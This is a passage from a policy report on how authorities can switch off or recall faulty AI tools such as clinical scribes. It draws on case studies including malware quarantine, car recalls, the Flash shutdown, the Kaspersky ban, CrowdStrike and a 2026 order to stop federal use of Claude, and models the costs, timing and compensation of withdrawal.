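A doctor logs in to a hosted AI scribe with an account. The scribe's vendor then sends the audio to a transcription service and the text to a language model. Each request includes a key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. If the vendor disables the surgery's account, the doctor cannot log in, though someone already logged in may keep access until the session expires. If the developer revokes the vendor's key, the developer's servers refuse the vendor's requests, and the scribe stops working for every surgery that depends on that key. A vendor may hold several keys, and the developer has to revoke all of them.

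The developer can also remove the model from its service, so requests for it return an error. Some vendors' software then shows an error message. Other software automatically sends the request to a different model, and the doctor may not notice that a model nobody has tested for clinical notes is now writing them.

If installed software updates itself, the supplier can publish an update that disables or deletes it. The supplier can instead build in an expiry date beforehand, so that the program stops working when the computer's clock reaches that date, even if the computer is offline. The company that makes the browser or operating system can also block a program, which is useful if the supplier refuses to act or has gone out of business.

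| Method | Who can use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys or accounts | Vendor or developer | Overlooked keys and newly opened accounts |
| Remove the model | Developer or cloud platform | Copies reserved for particular customers |
| Force an update | Supplier of installed software | Machines that are offline or refuse updates |
| Build in an expiry date | Supplier, in advance | Older versions without the date |
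| Block the program | Maker of the browser or operating system | Old browsers and other platforms |

### A trial of disconnecting customers

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) compared disconnecting customers with emailing them. They worked with a European internet provider whose customers owned devices infected with Mirai, malware that spreads between internet-connected equipment such as cameras. They randomly assigned 123 customers to three groups. The provider moved one group to a restricted network, emailed another, and did not contact the third for 14 days.

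Customers on the restricted network could open only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of clean-up tools. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They received the same information by email.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted network | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
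| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

The clean-up rate was high even among owners who received no notice, partly because restarting a device removes this malware. About 37% of the infections in that group vanished within an hour. Restarting a computer does not end a surgery's use of an AI scribe, so forcing a change would probably make more difference for a scribe, compared with doing nothing, than it did for the malware.

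The trial was too small to show that email has no effect. With about 40 customers in each group, the results are compatible with anything from email lowering the clean-up rate by 15 percentage points to raising it by 20. The much larger experiments on website owners found that email helps. The evidence that the restricted network worked is stronger, but its advantage over no notice could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 34 points.

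Customers on the restricted network still had to clean their devices, so the restriction was also not a complete switch-off. They could restore their connection immediately by submitting a form that described what they had done, but the provider removed this option after repeated quarantines. Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at a medium-sized provider in 2017, so 528 of the quarantines were repeats.

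The trial therefore mainly tests whether people act when they lose something they need and the reason appears on their screen. They acted even when they misunderstood the problem. For example, some ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a different device. Rewriting the page in plainer language made no clear difference. The clean-up rate was 92% with the new page and 88% with the old one, which the provider had used earlier.

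An AI vendor could use the same method for tasks that only the surgery can do. For example, it could suspend the surgery's account until the manager confirmed that staff had deleted a downloaded copy. The login screen could show the reason and whom to call. But vendors may be reluctant to suspend paying customers. Çetin and colleagues expect restricted networks to be hard to expand because internet providers have little incentive to use them.

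### Remote repairs to cars

Car manufacturers have better statistics on recalls that require little or no action from owners. Most recalls require a visit to a dealership, but GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) reports that a growing number need only an over-the-air software update. According to GAO, manufacturers had repaired 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 within 15 months of a remedy becoming available.

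Tesla has carried out recalls both by remote update and in garages, which allows a rough comparison within one company. In NHTSA's list of completion rates after two years, five large Tesla recalls handled by remote update covered about 1.87 million cars and had a combined rate of 98.6%, with individual rates from 96.5% to 99.7%. Three smaller recalls that required work in a garage covered about 20,700 cars and had a combined rate of 85.3%.

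The 13-point difference is probably a better guide to the effect of remote updates than the difference between Tesla and the whole industry, because Tesla's cars are relatively new and owners of new cars comply more with recalls of any kind. But a garage repair may also have to wait for parts, and because of such differences NHTSA warns against comparing recalls. Even with remote updates, about 26,000 cars in the five recalls still lacked the correction after two years.

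A high completion rate shows only that cars received an update, which may not have cured the fault. After crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 into whether Tesla's remote correction to its Autopilot driving system had worked. NHTSA (2025) now classes every recall with a remote remedy as high risk, alongside recalls involving air bags or more than 150,000 light vehicles. An authority that accepts an update to an AI scribe instead of a switch-off would likewise have to test the new version.

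Manufacturers also have to build the update channel before they need it. In 2024 Tesla resolved 99.2% of its recalls remotely, while Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, did so for one of its 72, according to Carscoops, a motoring website. Unlike the owner of a repaired car, a doctor whose AI scribe stops working has a reason to look for a way around the block.

### How Adobe blocked Flash

In July 2017, Adobe announced that it would end Flash Player, a program that ran animations, games and forms inside web browsers. It stopped supporting Flash on 31 December 2020. On 12 January 2021 it began blocking Flash content, and many organisations looked for a way around the block.

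Versions of Flash released since mid-2020 contained an expiry date. Data Horde's *A Preview of the Flash Kill Switch* explains that once the computer's clock reached 12 January 2021, a button linking to an Adobe web page replaced the content. Apple had already removed Flash support from Safari in September 2020, and Google and Mozilla scheduled its removal from Chrome and Firefox for late January. The blocked program could remain on the computer, so Adobe had been prompting users to uninstall it since October 2020.

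These measures had several exceptions. Adobe let business administrators list websites where Flash would still run in browsers that had not disabled it. Adobe strongly discouraged using this option, but directed businesses that still needed Flash to HARMAN, which sold continued support. Flash versions from before mid-2020 had no expiry date. Older versions of Chrome could block Flash as out of date, but users could still choose to run it once.

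The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had moved most, but not all, of its critical tax forms to other technology before the deadline. On 18 January, SARS (2021) apologised to taxpayers for the disruption. Adobe had told everyone to remove Flash, but six days after the apology SARS released its own browser so that taxpayers could complete the forms that still needed it (*Update on Adobe Flash player issues*, 2021).

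A railway depot in Dalian, China, apparently did not expect the shutdown of Adobe Flash. Staff lost access to their dispatch system on the morning of 12 January and, according to TechNode (2021), spent 20 hours trying to reverse the update. Inquirer's *As Adobe Flash comes to an end, trains in China stop running* reports that they eventually installed a pirated copy of Flash. The depot later denied that trains had stopped and blamed errors on several newer computers, according to TechTheLead.

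These cases show that three and a half years' notice did not prepare every organisation, and that a switch-off can push some users towards riskier software. A pirated copy of Flash gets no security fixes from Adobe and may contain malware. With only individual cases, we cannot tell how common such workarounds were. The Dalian staff also lost time working out what had happened, so a blocked AI tool should display the reason, as Adobe's button did for people who clicked it.

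### The American prohibition of Kaspersky

The US government has also forced a supplier to withdraw software from its users. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian company, from supplying antivirus software in the United States. The department feared that the Russian government could use the software to spy on Americans or install malware.

The department's investigation had taken almost three years, but the prohibition took effect in two stages over about three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred new agreements between Kaspersky and American customers from 20 July. From 29 September, Kaspersky could no longer send updates to existing customers, and nobody could resell the software in the United States or build it into other products. The department was particularly concerned about products sold under other companies'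 names, because their users were less likely to know they were running Kaspersky's code.

The prohibition did not require anyone to stop using the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) says that people who kept using it would face no legal penalty but would bear the risks. Antivirus software becomes less useful without updates because it cannot recognise new threats. An AI model on a local computer might work as well as before, so ending its updates would put much less pressure on users to stop.

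Kaspersky went further than the order required and agreed to transfer its American consumer customers, about one million people, to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango Group. It began emailing customers on 5 September. From 17 September, an update deleted Kaspersky's program from Windows computers and installed UltraAV.

Many users were surprised and angry. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* quotes one who woke up to find Kaspersky "completely gone from my system". Some users could not uninstall UltraAV, or found it came back after a restart. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, said the episode proved that Kaspersky had "total control of your machine". Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted Kaspersky's removal but objected to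 another product being installed without warning or consent.

The companies replied that they had notified everyone with a valid email address and that customers could have cancelled beforehand. But the emails did not make clear that the replacement would be automatic. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* reports that one email told customers to expect instructions for activating a new account. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports Pango's further argument that most people pay little attention to antivirus software, so requiring them to act would have left many unprotected.

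The experience with notices makes Pango's argument plausible, but it justifies automatic removal better than automatic replacement with an unfamiliar product. A supplier could disable the old program, list alternatives and let the user choose. This would leave a gap in antivirus protection until the user picked one. A doctor can type notes for a few days, so there is less reason to install another scribe without asking.

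Businesses and other organisations were not part of the automatic transfer. In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott of the security company Bitsight tracked which organisations' computers contacted Kaspersky's update servers. By 30 November, two months after updates became illegal, only 58% of the American organisations they had seen using Kaspersky earlier in the year appeared to have stopped. More than 1,000, including 19 government agencies, were still contacting the servers.

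These organisations were free to keep using the product, so the 58% is not a completion rate for a recall. The prohibition also does not explain the whole decline, since use fell by 69% in Germany, which had only issued a warning, and by about 64% worldwide. Bitsight's method may overstate residual use, because some connections could come from researchers and computers that request updates do not necessarily receive them. Still, the figures suggest that organisations may keep a product for months after its supplier has had to stop maintaining it.

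### Copies and users that a switch-off misses

An update that disables a tool will not reach machines that are offline. The supplier can reduce this problem by making the tool check for permission every few days and refuse to run if it cannot reach the server. But a care home with an unreliable connection could then lose access to the tool even though nobody had recalled it.

Some customers "pin" a version, meaning they set their systems to keep it instead of accepting new ones. They may have good reasons, such as having tested that version with their other software. A pinned program on a local computer never receives the disabling update. The developer can still remove a pinned hosted model, because it runs on the developer's servers. But if the developer repairs only the newest version, vendors whose software requests an older one by its date will still have the fault.

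Resale under another name hinders a switch-off less than it hinders a notice. If Tandem disabled its scribe for everyone, Accurx Scribe would stop too, even in surgeries that had never heard of Tandem. An order to Accurx alone would leave Tandem's other customers using the same tool. The authority should therefore order the switch-off from the company furthest up the supply chain that can stop the faulty product without stopping many safe ones.

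Users may also replace the tool with something worse. Kaspersky argued that the US ban could push organisations towards less effective security products, according to ITPro's *What does the Kaspersky ban mean for businesses?*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern also applies to AI scribes. A doctor who loses an approved scribe may paste the same conversation into a personal chatbot account, which the health service cannot monitor.

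In the invented example of a scribe used by 5,000 organisations, a switch-off after one day that missed 5% of them cut exposure over 30 days from 150,000 organisation-days to 12,250, a reduction of 92%. If 30% of the 4,750 organisations it reached immediately moved to a tool with the same fault, they would add 41,325 organisation-days, bringing the total to 53,575 and the reduction to 64%. This is still much better than the 16% reduction from notices. The switch-off would do as badly as notices if about 83% of the organisations it reached moved to an equally dangerous substitute, or about 41% moved to one twice as dangerous.

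### The CrowdStrike failure

A supplier that can change every copy of a program can also break every computer that runs it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. It disrupted most GP practices in England because it affected EMIS, a system that holds their appointments and patient records.

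CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they started and could not download the fix. Someone usually had to start each computer in recovery mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person first had to find a recovery key. Large companies could send technicians from desk to desk, but a charity with three computers and no IT staff would have to wait for outside help.

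Suppose a faulty disabling update crashed three computers at each of 5,000 organisations, and a technician needed an hour to travel to each site and half an hour to repair each computer. The visits would take 12,500 hours in total. Fifty technicians working eight hours a day would need more than six working weeks. Talking staff through the repair by telephone would be faster if the instructions were simple enough.

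Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind, but that setting did not apply to the type of update that failed. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. Releasing in stages makes sense for a disabling update too. The supplier could send it to 1% of computers, check after an hour that they still worked, and then send it to the rest. But letting customers postpone the update would make the switch-off less reliable.

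Revoking a key is much safer than forcing an update, because it changes nothing on the user's computer and the supplier can restore access after a mistake. Revoking a key can still cause harm if other software depends on the tool. An authority should therefore prefer to cut off a hosted service at the server, and use a forced update only for copies that would otherwise keep running.

### When a switch-off is enough

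Switching a tool off centrally can be enough on its own if every copy needs a server that a cooperative supplier controls, and if the supplier can identify all the keys and accounts involved. Users must also be able to manage without the tool and be unlikely to replace it with something equally dangerous. The tool must have left nothing behind that needs correcting. A hosted program that suggests titles for a charity's newsletter could meet all these conditions. If a tool fails any of them, the authority also needs to contact the users.

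The AI scribe in the Surrey surgery is easy to recall in some respects. Its model runs on a few companies' servers, so its suppliers could stop it without the practice manager's help. A developer can also act on a much larger scale, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

But the scribe does not meet at least one of the conditions, because the notes it has already written stay in patients' records. It may not meet another if doctors turn to personal chatbot accounts. Even the technical part requires knowledge the authority may lack. If the fault is in a language model, someone has to find out which vendors use it, and this information is often missing from public documents. If a vendor's software automatically switches to another model, someone has to check whether the new one has the same fault.

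A supplier that hosts its tool centrally could still ignore an order to switch it off. If a foreign supplier did so, the authority could ask internet providers to block the service. Staff could get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country, or use another website that offers the same model.

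## Replacing the tool, and deciding how fast to stop

The morning after their AI scribe is switched off, the doctors at the Surrey surgery still have consultations to record. They can go back to typing their notes, but most will want a substitute. The surgery then has to repeat much of the work it did to adopt the old scribe, and check what that scribe left in patients' records. Because a hasty change can also do harm, an authority should estimate how long this will take before it sets a deadline.

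### The work for one practice

The practice manager first has to find every place where staff use the tool. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) advised contractors to list their own uses of the model and any third-party products that contained it. They then had to review their contracts, plan the move and check that the replacement met their own rules. A surgery has to take much the same steps with fewer people.

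An English practice can look for a substitute in NHS England's registry of 30 suppliers. But if the fault is in a language model, the practice has to ask whether the new scribe uses the same one. The practice also needs a new privacy assessment and a new clinical safety case, because the existing ones describe the old product.

The most urgent task is saving data. Accurx deletes most transcripts after 30 days, so the practice should ask it on the first day to stop the deletions. An authority could help by ordering the vendor to disable new recordings but leave existing material readable.

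Nobody seems to have measured how long all this takes. The hours below are rough guesses for a practice where six doctors and four other staff use the scribe.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the order applies, tell staff and switch off | 2 |
| Save templates, drafts and transcripts | 3 |
| Compare substitutes and sign a contract | 8 |
| Set up accounts and connect the record system | 4 |
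| Redo the privacy assessment | 6 |
| Redo the clinical safety case | 12 |
| Train ten people for an hour each | 10 |
| Check 200 past notes at three minutes each | 10 |
| Total | 55 |

At £40 an hour, the work costs £2,200. For the invented scribe, used by 5,000 practices, the total is 275,000 hours, or £11 million. A third of the time goes on the privacy assessment and the safety case, which are nearly the same for every practice that picks the same substitute. If a regional health body wrote both and each practice spent four hours adapting them, the practices would save 70,000 hours in total.

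Doctors also lose time while they wait. If the scribe saved each of the six doctors 20 minutes a day, the practice loses two hours every working day. After 28 days, it has lost more time than the whole changeover takes.

Most practices can't check every old note. Six doctors who each see 25 patients a day produce 18,000 notes in 120 working days, and reading them all at three minutes each would take 900 hours. A random sample of 200 notes has an 87% chance of including at least one faulty note if the fault affects one note in 100, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000. A targeted search is better when the authority can describe the fault. If the scribe omits drug allergies, for example, the practice can start with patients who have an allergy on record and take regular medicines.

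### Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural networks

The United States has tried before to make thousands of small sites replace a product. A March 2020 law set up a programme, known as "rip and replace", to pay smaller carriers to remove telephone equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the government considered a security risk. Many of these carriers serve rural areas and had chosen the equipment because it was cheap.

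Congress provided $1.9 billion. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved costs of $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion. The FCC therefore offered each carrier about 39.5% of its approved costs. A carrier with $10 million in approved costs would receive $3.95 million and have to cover the other $6.05 million itself.

Carriers had a year from receiving their first payment to finish, and many asked for more time because of the funding shortfall, shortages of equipment and tower crews, and bad weather. In 2024 the FCC reported that about 40% of participants could not finish without more funding. Its chair warned that some might have to shut down part of their networks, which could leave some areas with no mobile service.

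In December 2024, four years and nine months after the law passed, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from the sale of radio spectrum. The FCC was still granting extensions in 2025, so full funding did not end the delays. In the meantime, the equipment the government considered dangerous mostly stayed in service.

Replacing a radio mast is far harder than replacing an AI scribe, so the timescale is a poor guide to how long clinics would need. The funding problem is more relevant. The government ordered the removal before it knew the cost, and small organisations with little money in reserve could not cover the shortfall. An authority planning to withdraw an AI tool could avoid this by asking a few dozen users for cost estimates before announcing a compensation fund.

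### Old versions of Windows

Microsoft stopped issuing free security updates for Windows XP on 8 April 2014, a date it had published years earlier. Net Applications, which tracked website visits, estimated that XP still ran on about 26% of desktop computers that month and about 16% a year later. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and StatCounter, which also measures web traffic, estimated that Windows 10 still accounted for about 42% of Windows desktop use that month.

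StatCounter's figure for Windows 10 rose to about 45% in December 2025. Few people are likely to have gone back to the old version, so the rise is probably noise in the estimates, which count page views rather than computers and miss machines that never go online. Even with a large error, a substantial minority of users had kept each version past its deadline.

Like the American prohibition of Kaspersky, the end of support for Windows 10 cuts off updates but lets people keep the program. It also shows how a supplier can sell extra time. Microsoft charges businesses $61 per computer for a first year of security updates, $122 for a second and $244 for a third. A charity with ten computers would pay $610 for one year and $4,270 for all three, by which time new computers might look cheaper. Home users could get a year for $30, and some could get it free.

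A paid extension makes continued use safer but also makes replacement easier to put off. Nobody has compared similar organisations with and without the offer, so it is hard to say which effect is larger. The British government's experience with Windows XP suggests that an extension achieves little unless someone checks what users do with the time. The government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for a year of extra XP updates for the public sector. In 2014 it told NHS trusts to have "robust plans" to move off old software by April 2015.

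The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2017 that the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether NHS organisations followed such advice. The office was investigating WannaCry, a cyberattack in May 2017 that disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 trusts and infected 595 GP practices. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7 and lacked a fix that Microsoft had already issued. XP was not the main cause, as fewer than 5% of NHS devices still ran it. Most of the NHS had eventually replaced XP, but some organisations had neglected software they were allowed to keep.

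### The order to stop using Claude

The US government's order about Claude lets us compare stopping in hours with stopping in months. It arose from a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also gave six months to "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department.

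The post did not make clear who had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, took it to mean only the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* described a six-month phase-out for agencies using the technology at various levels. An agency could have read the post either way, and agencies responded at very different speeds.

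| Agency | Response | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies | Suspended Claude on its AI testing platform | 27 February |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Told its AI leaders within an hour that it would disable Claude | 27 February |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Claude from its systems | By the end of that week |
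| Energy | Still reviewing its contracts and uses | 17 March |
| Pentagon | Had moved about 90% of its classified work | 10 September |

HHS had only given Claude to all its staff in December. According to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026), thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and an agency leader said that people had lost work. FedScoop reported that HHS had told staff it would preserve their history, so some of this work may have been inaccessible rather than deleted, though that would hardly have mattered to someone with a deadline the next day.

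HHS staff could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. Those alternatives made losing Claude manageable for people who used it as a chatbot, but not for teams that had built software on it. The HHS leader told The Hill that those teams would have "a ton of work".

Nearly three weeks after the post, technology leaders at several agencies told The Hill that they had received no formal guidance. An adviser at one civilian agency did not know whether the order covered contractors who used Claude for their own work but not directly for the government. NHS England's letter about AI scribes had left practices with a similar problem, though it came through an official channel.

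On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, paused the ban while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. She delayed her ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). GSA (2026) then withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic's products. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log in again. The agencies that obeyed fastest went through a shutdown and a restoration in about five weeks, while those that waited for guidance avoided both and may well wait again next time.

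The government soon became less determined to keep Claude out. In April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September GSA was still offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user, and Anthropic extended the deal to the end of October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026).

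The Pentagon continued removing Anthropic's products. On 5 March its chief information officer had told all its branches to do so within 180 days, by 1 September. The California court found that Anthropic had no means to access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, so the company could not have done the removal for them. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the move if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

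Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why replacing a model can take months even when the swap itself takes minutes. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there took months. She also worried that people who had learned over months which of Claude's answers to distrust might at first look for the same mistakes in the new model and miss its different ones. In the same way, a doctor who has learned that the old scribe confuses similar drug names may not notice that the new one leaves out doses.

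On 27 August, six months after Trump's post, Judge Lin ruled that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a different law. This let the Pentagon keep treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk and removing Claude. Judge Lin's ruling in California also stayed in effect, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

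The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to the Taiwanese news report *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until that month, including in operations against Iran.

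Accounts differ on how disruptive the change was. Michael called the transition "great" and said some users preferred the new models. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Palantir supplies Maven, the intelligence system that contained Claude, and Michael had helped to bring about the ban, so both had reason to play down any trouble. A former defence official told the BBC that removing a tool so deeply built into other systems would be painful. Nobody independent seems to have measured how much work the change took or whether the quality of analysis suffered.

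One of the largest organisations in the world, with its own engineers and several suppliers competing to help, needed seven months to remove one model. A surgery may need less time because it has no classified network and may use the model in only one product. But it cannot rewrite its software to use another model, so it has to wait for its vendor to do that.

### When the interruption does the harm

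Patients sometimes depend on a recalled product. The Philips recall of 2021 covered more than five million breathing machines containing foam that could release toxic material. Most treated sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night. Others were ventilators, some of which kept patients alive.

Philips told people with sleep apnoea to stop using their machines and talk to their doctor about other treatments, but told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop or change their treatment before talking to their doctor. A ventilator patient faced an uncertain risk from the foam but could die within minutes without the machine.

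Even for sleep apnoea patients, stopping treatment carried risks. Untreated patients sleep badly, are more likely to fall asleep while driving, and have higher rates of heart problems. Many patients waited more than a year for a replacement machine. ResMed, Philips's main competitor, could not meet the extra demand because it was short of computer chips. Some patients therefore kept using the recalled machines even though they had read the notice. A regulator would have been wrong to treat their continued use as a failure of communication.

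The danger from the foam also stayed uncertain. Philips later published tests that it said showed little risk to most users, but in 2023 the FDA judged the testing inadequate and asked for more. For more than two years, patients and doctors had to weigh the known harm of going without treatment against the disputed harm of the foam.

The Change Healthcare outage shows the effect of losing an administrative tool. Change, part of the UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between American health providers and insurers. On 21 February 2024 it disconnected its systems after criminals broke in. For its customers, this was much like a central switch-off without notice, although nobody had ordered a withdrawal.

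The American Medical Association surveyed more than 1,400 people in medical practices between 26 March and 3 April, about five weeks into the outage. Eighty per cent said their practice had lost revenue from unpaid claims, and 85% said it had put extra staff time into billing. Fifty-five per cent had used personal funds to cover the practice's expenses, and 31% had been unable to meet their payroll. The association said small practices were hit especially hard. The survey was informal, and practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, an American practice with little cash cannot go long without being paid.

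The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. About two-thirds said switching to another claims processor was difficult or very difficult. Every customer wanted to switch at the same time, and each new connection had to be set up and tested.

An AI scribe is much less critical than a ventilator or a payment system, because doctors can type their own notes. But some AI tools are becoming harder to do without. A clinic that has let its typists go, or that books more patients each day because the scribe saves time, can't immediately return to its old way of working. An authority should ask users how they would manage without the tool, because the answer may have changed since they bought it.

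### A rule for choosing the speed

A simple rule can help an authority weigh the harm of continued use against the harm of interruption. Let *h* be the expected harm per day of continued use and *g* the expected harm per day without the tool. Let *T* be the number of days until a replacement is ready, and *D* the extra harm from a rushed changeover, such as lost drafts, untrained staff and a safety case that nobody has read properly. All the harms have to be in the same unit, such as serious incidents per practice.

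If a practice uses the old tool until the replacement is ready, its expected harm is *hT*. If it stops at once, its expected harm is *gT* plus *D*. Stopping at once is better when *gT* + *D* is less than *hT*, or, rearranged:

(*h* − *g*)*T* > *D*

Suppose *h* is 0.02, *g* is 0.015 and *D* is 0.1. Continued use then causes one incident every 50 days on average, and going without the tool causes one every 67 days.

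| | Replacement in 30 days | Replacement in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the tool until then (*hT*) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Stop at once (*gT* + *D*) | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| (*h* − *g*)*T* | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Better choice | Stop at once | Phased exit |

The break-even point is 20 days. A longer wait for a replacement favours stopping sooner, because a rushed stop disrupts the practice only once, while every extra day with the faulty tool adds net harm. This holds only when *h* is larger than *g*. For a ventilator patient *g* is far larger, so the patient should keep the machine until a replacement arrives, however long that takes.

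The rule also applies to HHS's shutdown. The California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model of its kind. If so, *h* for HHS staff was close to zero, and there was no safety reason to give them hours rather than weeks to save their work. HHS may still have had legal or political reasons to obey quickly, but *h* does not include those.

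A phased exit can do better than the table suggests, because the table assumes that everyone keeps using the faulty tool until the last day. If use falls steadily to zero over the 30 days, and the exit is orderly enough to avoid *D*, the expected harm is 0.525, slightly less than the 0.55 from stopping at once. The break-even point then rises from 20 days to 40. The authority could reduce the harm further by stopping the most dangerous uses first. It could also order a capability restriction that lowers *h* while users wait. If switching off medication summaries cut *h* to 0.016 without changing *g*, then (*h* − *g*)*T* would be only 0.03 over 30 days, well below *D*.

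The rule leaves out several things, starting with who suffers the harm. Losing the tool takes up the practice's own doctors' time, while most of the harm from a faulty note falls on patients. If the practice counts only half of that harm, its *h* is 0.01, less than its *g*, and it will decide to keep the scribe until a replacement arrives. Putting liability on practices, as NHS England's letter did, is one way to make them count more of the harm. An authority should count all of it and include people outside the practice, such as the hospital doctor who relies on the practice's referral letter.

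Uncertainty about *h* matters too, especially when the authority can reduce it quickly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *h* is 0.01 and a 10% chance that it is 0.11. The average is still 0.02, so with a replacement ten days away, a phased exit is still better under the rule, with an expected harm of 0.2. But if two days of testing would reveal the true value, the authority can test first and stop only if *h* is 0.11. That lowers the expected harm to 0.134, less than either choice in the table. Testing is worth less when the harm could be irreversible. If a tool might be helping someone attack a hospital's network, two more days could be far too long, and an average over many small incidents is the wrong way to measure the danger.

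Finally, the four quantities can change. *T* depends on how many organisations need a substitute at once. If other vendors can set up 200 practices a day, the last of 5,000 will wait 25 working days, even if the first is ready in one. *g* can rise with time, as it did for practices whose savings ran out during the Change outage. It also rises if staff turn to something worse. One Pentagon official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but someone who believes it will be strongly tempted to use the personal account for work.

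An authority will rarely have good numbers for any of this, but it can still use rough ones to find which estimate the decision depends on. In the example with a 30-day wait, raising *g* from 0.015 to 0.017 reverses the answer. The authority would then do better to ask twenty practices how they are coping without the tool than to argue about the exact rate of errors in the notes.

### Who should pay

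There is a strong case for charging the supplier of a faulty product. The supplier profited from the sale, could have tested more, and will take more care next time if it has to pay. Car makers already repair recalled vehicles for free. A scribe vendor could refund the unused part of each subscription and pay each practice's £2,200 changeover cost.

The objection to making AI vendors pay for changeovers is that many could not afford it. Suppose the invented scribe costs £50 per doctor per month. A practice with six doctors pays £3,600 a year, and 5,000 such practices bring in £18 million. Paying for every changeover would cost £11 million, or 61% of a year's revenue. A young company might go bankrupt, and its customers would then get nothing. Having to pay could also make vendors slower to report faults. Compulsory insurance would cover the changeover costs but make products more expensive,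 and a fine for late reporting could reduce delays.

The supplier has less reason to pay when the government changes its mind about a product that has stayed the same. The rural carriers bought equipment that was legal at the time, and the government wanted it removed for national security, which benefits everyone. It is reasonable for the state to pay in such cases. However, carriers that had paid more for equipment from other suppliers got no compensation, and they may be less cautious next time. Underfunding still seems worse, because the carriers that could not afford to replace their equipment kept it.

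If nobody arranges compensation, someone still has to pay for the replacement. After the Claude order, a government contracts lawyer told The Hill that contractors might agree to change suppliers but reserve the right to charge the government for the extra cost. A GP practice or a charity usually has no such contract, so it pays the cost itself. Making deployers pay has some merit if they ignored a clear requirement, such as completing a safety case. But it is unfair to a practice that did its checks properly, and it rewards practices that quietly keep using the tool.

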